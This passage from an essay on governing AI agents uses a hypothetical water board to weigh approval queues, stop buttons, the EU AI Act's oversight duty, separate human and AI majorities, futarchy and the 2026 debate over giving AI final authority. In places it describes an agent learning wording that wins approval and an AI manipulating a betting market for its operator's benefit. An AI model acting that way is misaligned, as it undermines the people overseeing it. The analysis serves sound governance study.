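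An action also becomes harder to undo as others come to depend on it. The engineer can close a valve half an hour after the system wrongly opened it. But by then the system has made 300 more requests, some of which relied on the valve being open, and a farmer may have flooded a field. The board could delay large actions by an hour to give the engineer time to cancel them, but this works only for actions that the system can plan an hour ahead.

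The engineer can also stop the system altogether. At ten requests a minute, an engineer who takes two minutes to notice a problem and press the stop button lets 20 more requests through. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a town may flood if its pumps stop during a storm. The board has to decide in advance what each pump and valve should do when the system stops.

A supervisor may hesitate because stopping is expensive and the danger is uncertain. If a halt costs $10,000 and carrying on could cause $1 million of damage, the supervisor should stop the system whenever the chance of that damage is above 1%. Most of those halts will prove unnecessary, so the organization's board must not punish the supervisor for them.

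Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to interrupting them. New users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder, a technology site, reports that this share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to an Anthropic study that The Greek Courier (2026) republished. These users are still supervising, but the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

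### Whether anyone can be accountable

Some harm will get past all these checks, and someone has to answer for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that when AI systems are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility can be satisfactory. They give each participant, human or AI, a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome, and set four conditions:

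- **Attributability:** only participants whose actions affected the outcome have a share.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that participant did and knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The conditions conflict in a feedback loop that contains both people and AI systems. In one such loop, a planning agent instructs a pump agent, the engineer responds to what the pumps do, and the planning agent adapts to the engineer's response. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy score of any AI agent in the loop.

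They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because everyone would have to predict at least one agent that is partly unpredictable. In the smallest such loop, with *n* participants, the shares can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Some outcomes depend only on participants in the loop, so nobody else can take the rest. Completeness is then impossible when

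Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

With three participants, the threshold is about 0.67. If both agents score 0.9 on acting and 0.8 on beliefs, Λ is 0.72. Each share is then at most 0.28, and the three add up to at most 0.84, so at least 16% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. This argument does not use non-vacuity.

The theorem does not apply to one-way review. If the engineer reviews the agents' proposals and the agents don't see the response until the next round, there is no loop within the round, so no outcome depends on everyone adapting to everyone else. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that such a group can divide responsibility fully, however autonomous its agents are. One-way review has some merit even without the theorem, because an agent that sees each response at once can learn what wording gets its requests approved. But the delay also prevents the agent from correcting a mistake until the next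 round.

The result depends mainly on the foreseeability condition, which is stricter than ordinary ideas of responsibility. Suppose the engineer, with no AI system involved, opens a valve knowing that there is a 10% chance of a flood, and it happens. Only the engineer caused the flood, so completeness assigns the engineer all the responsibility, but foreseeability allows at most 10%. The conditions therefore conflict even for one person acting alone. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such cases below the threshold by assuming that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1.

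The limit on foresight is also doubtful. An agent can be highly autonomous and still predictable from its record. If it has flooded the village in 95 of the last 100 storms, the engineer can expect a flood in the next one without knowing the agent's reasoning. The paper's appendix includes a term for how common the outcome is, but the final bound leaves it out.

The model also leaves out the board that bought the system and the company that trained it, though a court would probably look at them first. Both are outside the loop, and the model treats the agents' behaviour as given, so neither counts as having affected the outcome. An AI agent can be assigned a share of the responsibility, so even when the four conditions hold, most of it may go to a machine that cannot pay compensation.

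Adding a fourth participant to the loop in the example would raise the maximum total to 1.12 and remove the conflict. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, spreading the work among more agents made it less likely that any of them would act. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 groups, but they acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is internally consistent. The theorem is best understood as a reason to drop the foreseeability condition, not as proof that nobody can be accountable.

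The law often assigns liability without requiring foresight. Employers, for example, can be liable for what their employees do at work even if they could not have foreseen it. Baum and colleagues argue for a similar principle in ethics, which they call strict moral answerability. On this view, whoever sets an agent to work must answer for what it does, even if they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions beforehand.

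### What the law requires of a human supervisor

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It applies to high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of water. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to

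- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation; and
- stop the system in a safe state.

This does not require anyone to approve each action. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. The engineer might satisfy it by checking one request in thirty, with a stop button and access to every valve. But the power to override a request is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know the request was made.

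Legal scholars disagree about how well the duty suits AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents in practice. It adds that Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent staff, but otherwise to do little more than watch the system and suspend it when risks arise. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring the form of oversight to vary from case to case, and finds that no existing tool for controlling agents while they run varies oversight in this way. Baum and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that limits set before the agent starts can count as human oversight under the Act.

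Their interpretation is plausible, because Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's autonomy and allows safeguards built in by the developer. Under it, the water board could combine limits, AI reviewers and a stop button. Supervisors can meet the oversight duty at these speeds, but only because it doesn't specify how much they must see or catch.

The Act is much stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person can make 20 checks an hour, 600 identifications an hour would need 60 people. Making the system wait for its supervisors is reasonable when a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty, but it would be impossible for valves in a storm.

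The EU has also postponed the deadline for complying with these duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the deadline for standalone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before, and that the oversight duties have not changed. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU has only given itself more time.

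Regulators could use that time to require evidence that supervisors catch mistakes. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether their staff notice them. The water board could likewise add a few harmful requests to the engineer's queue each week, with a safeguard to stop them from taking effect, and publish how many the engineer blocked. If the engineer blocked only 14% of them, the board would have to change how it supervises the system, even if the engineer could override every request.

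## Keeping some decisions for people through vetoes, separate majorities and reserved questions

The water board's members decide what the pumps are for, even if an engineer can override a single request. If some of those members are AI systems, the board needs a rule for when the human members want one thing and the AI members another.

### Separate majorities

If the ten copies of the AI system and the nine people each have one vote, the copies can pass anything by themselves. Dividing one vote among the copies would prevent this, but a board that considers each copy a separate member might not accept that.

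Under a concurrent majority rule, a proposal passes only if two or more groups each approve it separately. On the water board, at least five people and at least six copies would have to approve. Adding copies would give them no advantage, because a proposal would still need five people's approval even if there were a thousand copies.

An amendment to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the regions that make up the country. In 2020, 50.7% of Swiss voters supported making companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, but the amendment failed because most cantons opposed it. In Northern Ireland, some decisions need substantial support from both unionist and nationalist members of the Assembly.

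The best-known theorist of the concurrent majority was the American politician John C. Calhoun, whose *A Disquisition on Government* appeared in 1851. Calhoun wanted the slaveholding states to be able to block decisions made by the rest of the country, but the enslaved people in those states had no veto. A concurrent majority protects only the groups named in the rule, so whoever writes the rule decides which groups are protected.

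The water board might want to give the people a veto without giving one to the copies. Requiring a majority of all nineteen votes plus a majority of the people wouldn't do this if the copies vote as a block, because the nine people would be one vote short of an overall majority even if they all agreed. To keep the final decision, the people would have to make the copies' votes advisory or limit their number.

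A human veto can also lose its effect. If five of the nine people always follow the AI system's advice, separate majorities produce the same decisions as letting the copies decide alone. The rule protects the people's right to refuse, but they can use that right only if they form their own views.

### What deadlock costs

If two groups each approve half of all proposals independently, and both must approve, only a quarter of proposals pass. A third group with its own veto would reduce this to an eighth. On factual questions the groups will usually agree more often than independent choices would, because both are trying to find the better option. If a majority of the people is right 73% of the time and the copies are right 90% of the time, separate majorities approve 66% of good proposals and 3% of bad ones. The copies alone would approve 90% and 10%. Adding the people's veto therefore stops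 seven more of every hundred bad proposals, but it also blocks 24 more of every hundred good ones.

Vetoes block change most when the two groups want different things. Suppose the board has cut water use by 20% in a drought. Most of the people would prefer a cut of 10%, and the copies would prefer 30%. Each group judges a proposal by how far it is from its own preference. The people will veto any larger cut and the copies will veto any smaller one, so the cut stays at 20%.

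If the drought then worsens, and both groups want cuts five percentage points larger each month, nothing can pass for two months. After that the people also want more than 20%, and the board can act. By then the copies, which wanted 30% from the start, will want 40%. With separate majorities, the board can therefore still respond to large changes, but not to changes smaller than the disagreement between the groups.

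Delay does more harm when everything else speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and illustrates this by imagining the last century at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. For institutions that did not speed up, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

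The same example shows why speeding up decisions isn't enough. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the missile negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks". A veto that forces people to wait can be very valuable when the first decision is likely to be wrong and cannot be reversed.

Deadlock also gives power to whoever keeps working. Northern Ireland's rules let either the largest unionist party or the largest nationalist party prevent a government from forming. The region had no functioning government for about five of the seven years from early 2017, while civil servants ran the departments. If the water board's members can't agree, the AI system that runs its pumps will keep running them.

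The board can reduce these problems by choosing in advance what happens when nobody agrees. Spain extends the previous year's budget if parliament doesn't pass a new one, while parts of the American government shut down if Congress doesn't approve funding. The water board could agree during a wet year that cuts will follow the level of the reservoir according to a fixed scale, unless both groups vote for something else. During a deadlock, cuts would then keep adjusting to the reservoir instead of staying at a level that suited last month's weather.

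### Voting on aims and betting on means

Separate majorities give both groups a say in everything. The board could instead divide questions by type, so that people choose the goals and whoever forecasts best chooses how to reach them. Robin Hanson proposed the most complete scheme of this kind in 2000 and called it futarchy. Voters choose a measure of how well things are going, and prices in betting markets determine which policies are adopted to raise it.

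Suppose the board's human members agree on a score from 0 to 100 that combines harvests, flood damage and household water supply over the next year. The board then opens two markets on whether to release water from the reservoir.

1. In the first market, a contract pays as many dollars as the final score, but only if the board releases the water. If it doesn't, the organisers cancel every trade and return the money.
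2. In the second market, the same contract counts only if the board does not release the water.
3. After a fixed period, the board compares the prices. If the first contract costs $64 and the second $58, traders expect a score six points higher with a release, so the board releases the water.
4. A year later the score turns out to be 61. Anyone who bought the first contract at $64 loses $3, and the seller gains $3.

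Traders have a reason to be accurate, and those who have been right gain more influence in the market without anybody having to test them. The market can also settle many questions a day while people vote on the measure once a year, which makes it attractive for a body whose members differ greatly in speed.

However, the AI system would soon dominate the betting, because daily batch auctions would remove its advantage in speed but not in accuracy. Suppose each of the ten traders starts with $100 and bets in the way that makes their money grow fastest in the long run. If the AI system is right 90% of the time and the nine people share an opinion that is right 60% of the time, the AI system would typically have more than half of the money after seven questions and about 90% after thirteen.

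If the aim is to find the right answer, this is not a defect, because the money goes to the best forecaster. But a market with only one rich, well-informed trader has lost its protection against manipulation. Hanson argues that if someone pushes a price up or down for their own purposes, other traders profit by correcting it. On the water board, nobody else would have the knowledge or money to correct the AI system. If its operator also sold hydroelectric power, losing a few dollars in the market could be a cheap way to get the water release it wanted.

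Another objection is that aims and means do not separate cleanly. Suppose a release would raise the harvest part of the score by six points and lower the household part by four. The market will choose the release only if a household point counts for less than one and a half harvest points. The farmers and the city would therefore argue over the formula just as they used to argue over the water. People also care about how a board reaches its goals, for instance whether it floods a field without asking the owner.

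Hanson can answer that voters may put anything they like into the measure, including a penalty for flooding fields without permission. Such additions eventually make the measure resemble a code of law, and an AI system that helps people write it has a good deal of influence over their aims. Futarchy is easier to defend for narrow questions, such as which pump will last longest, where people already agree on what counts as success.

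Dividing questions by type also requires someone to classify them. The AI system can describe a dispute about who should go short of water as technical, while people can reserve every question they expect to lose. The board could reserve a short list of subjects in advance, such as sharing water in a drought, admitting members and changing the voting rules, and let any three people add a question to the list for one meeting. This would slow some decisions, but three people would have to agree to delay a question that wasn't already on the list.

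### Protecting people who are outnumbered and outpaced

A list of reserved questions helps only as long as the other members can't repeal it. Constitutions usually protect important rights by requiring more than a simple majority to change them, but that works badly against voters who can be copied. If a change needs two thirds of all votes, 18 copies can outvote nine people, and if it needs nine tenths, 81 copies can. The people would need a separate veto over changes to their own rights, or a clause that nobody may change. Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids amendments to its principles of human dignity and democracy.

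Permanent rules can also protect injustice. The American constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove people's will to reverse them.

Rules also need someone to enforce them. Dean Ball, who leads an OpenAI team studying the long-term future of institutions, opens *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" are enough to restrain people who want power. Hume's and Hart's accounts of equality suggest that written rights would be especially weak against AI systems with no reason to fear human resistance.

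Shulman and Bostrom say the practical problem is keeping a protective policy in force indefinitely when the people it protects are "outnumbered and outpaced". Speed matters because political upheavals could also come faster. If wars, revolutions and seizures of property happen once a century on average in human history, and digital societies go through them a thousand times as fast, there would be one about every five weeks, or some 800 in an eighty-year life. A person who had a 99% chance of keeping their property each time would have about one chance in 3,000 of still having it at the end. For a 90% chance overall, the risk of losing it each time could be no more than about one in 7,600. A right that is safe by today's standards would therefore give almost no protection over a lifetime.

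The two philosophers suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the protections, including when they design their successors. They also suggest "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. The parties could build one together, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Or the less capable side could build it and the more capable side could inspect it, but this fails if the less capable side can't build one that is good enough. People would be the less capable side, so they would have to build their treaty bots while they still could.

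Creating minds that will support a human privilege also raises an ethical problem. Parents try to pass on their values through teaching and example, but many people would object to parents who fixed a child's political loyalties by editing its genes. Shulman and Bostrom take this worry seriously, and in another paper they add that consent is a poor safeguard when somebody has engineered it. They do not think it is generally wrong to give an AI system particular motives, since it must have some.

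Their strongest practical argument is that protecting people might take very few resources. They imagine future minds that gain far more well-being from each unit of resources than humans do. Giving those minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01% would be almost as good for total well-being as giving the minds everything. It could also be more than 90% as desirable to humans as having everything themselves, because advanced AI would have made total resources so much larger. They compare the humans' share with the money that societies willingly spend on white rhinos and the British royal family.

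The royal family in this comparison keeps its palaces but has lost almost all its power to govern. A protected income might satisfy people who care mainly about how well they live, but it would not satisfy those who want to keep making collective decisions. It would also last only as long as the minds in charge chose to provide it.

### The dispute over the last word in 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give up final authority over decisions. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) wrote that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to systems far more intelligent than people. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's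 chief executive, as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Axios stood by its report.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models, which should guide their development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The code puts human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

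The best argument for this position is that people who keep control for too long lose some benefits but can change their minds later, while people who give it up to a system with different aims may never be able to take it back. Many people also value governing themselves even when they do it badly. Amodei accepts part of this. Mills quotes him as saying that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

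The main difficulty is that a legal right to decide does not guarantee actual control. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) argues that organisations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody is able to refuse. McKee's test is whether a particular person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and has something to lose by failing to do so. Among other remedies, McKee proposes publishing how long a company takes to build a system alongside how long it takes to check it. A water board could meet every clause of a code like Microsoft's and still fail McKee's test if its members approved everything put to them.

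**Gradual transfer.** Supporters of handing over decisions as AI systems earn trust often argue that once statistics show self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, insisting on human drivers causes avoidable deaths. Amodei has said that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. On the water board, the human majority is right on factual decisions 73% of the time and the AI system 90% of the time, so leaving these decisions to the human majority means 17 more mistakes in every hundred. If some of those mistakes cause people to drown, the board needs a very good reason to keep deciding this way.

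But a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a system causes a disaster in fewer than one decision in a thousand, the board would need about 3,000 decisions without a disaster. At one decision a day, that would take more than eight years. Cars build up such a record quickly because there are many of them, and regulators can withdraw a bad model. There is no comparable fleet of systems governing countries, and such a system may behave differently once nobody can remove it.

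In his reply to Axios, Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is useful, but many tasks also involve some governing. For example, when the water board's AI system completes the task of scheduling releases, it also determines whose fields go without water.

**Equal standing for AI persons.** Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a being with both moral powers has valid claims. This is hard to reconcile with the other two positions, which both start from human authority. Bostrom and Shulman add a principle against discrimination by material. If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, running on silicon does not lower one's moral status. The best argument for equal standing is the history of exclusion that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point to. If AI persons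 come to exist, permanent human control would make them a subordinate caste.

The main difficulty is that equal standing combined with equal votes could transfer power completely, and much faster than any gradual transfer would. Requiring a separate majority in each group is a compromise that lets both keep a veto without treating either as superior. Across a whole society, though, this would mean deadlock on every question that divided the two groups.

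Some of the disagreement among the companies is about wording. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Castro observes that this resembles Amodei's stated position. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei accused rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" without changing what they build, and that Suleyman agreed with him. The companies are all automating increasingly complex work, so their decisions about what to automate are better evidence of their views than their slogans.

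A more lasting disagreement is over whether anyone still has a choice. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told a Harvard audience that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will come to run governments and companies, and that people hold this view because the outcome seems inevitable rather than good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory who does not want AI to rule humanity but sees no alternative and thinks it better than extinction. One employee is thin evidence of a consensus, but people who believe an outcome is inevitable have little reason to design vetoes against it.

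Others object that the companies shouldn't be the ones having this argument. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, writes that nobody voted to have machines replace people, so promises of democratic control sound hollow. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a citizens' assembly, representing humanity's diversity and independent of companies and governments, should decide how fast the most advanced AI develops. This would reserve for people the question that the others depend on. But the assembly would still need a government to enforce its decisions.

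### What the public accepts and experts expect

Support for giving AI a role in government depends heavily on what a survey asks. In 2019, IE University in Madrid asked about 2,500 Europeans whether they would let an AI make important decisions about running their country, and a quarter were in favour. In 2021, the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain, while 69% of people in Britain were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were against.

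The two results don't show that support doubled in two years, because both the wording and the countries changed. The later question also proposed reducing the number of politicians, which many people would welcome regardless of who took the seats. Neither survey included a question about whether people could dismiss or overrule the AI, so neither indicates how they would feel about giving it the last word. Both surveys also came before most people had used a chatbot.

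Americans have been more cautious about creating AI systems that might deserve a say. In a representative survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, with 3,500 responses collected in 2021 and 2023, 69% of adults in 2023 supported banning sentient AI and 38% supported legal rights for it. Legal rights can also mean protection from cruelty, so even the 38% may not favour giving AI systems a vote.

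Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people for forecasts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The participants, who answered in February and March 2025, included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. The median participant gave such systems a 20% chance of existing by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that people who find digital minds likely or important were probably overrepresented.

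Participants also answered assuming that the first digital mind would appear by 2040. They expected that within a decade the public would moderately support basic protection from harm for digital minds, but would give only limited support to full civil rights. They disagreed about whether this would become a major political issue. Yet the median forecast was that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds could together have as much capacity for well-being as a billion humans. If both forecasts are right, the pressure to decide who makes final decisions will grow much faster than voters' willingness to share that power.
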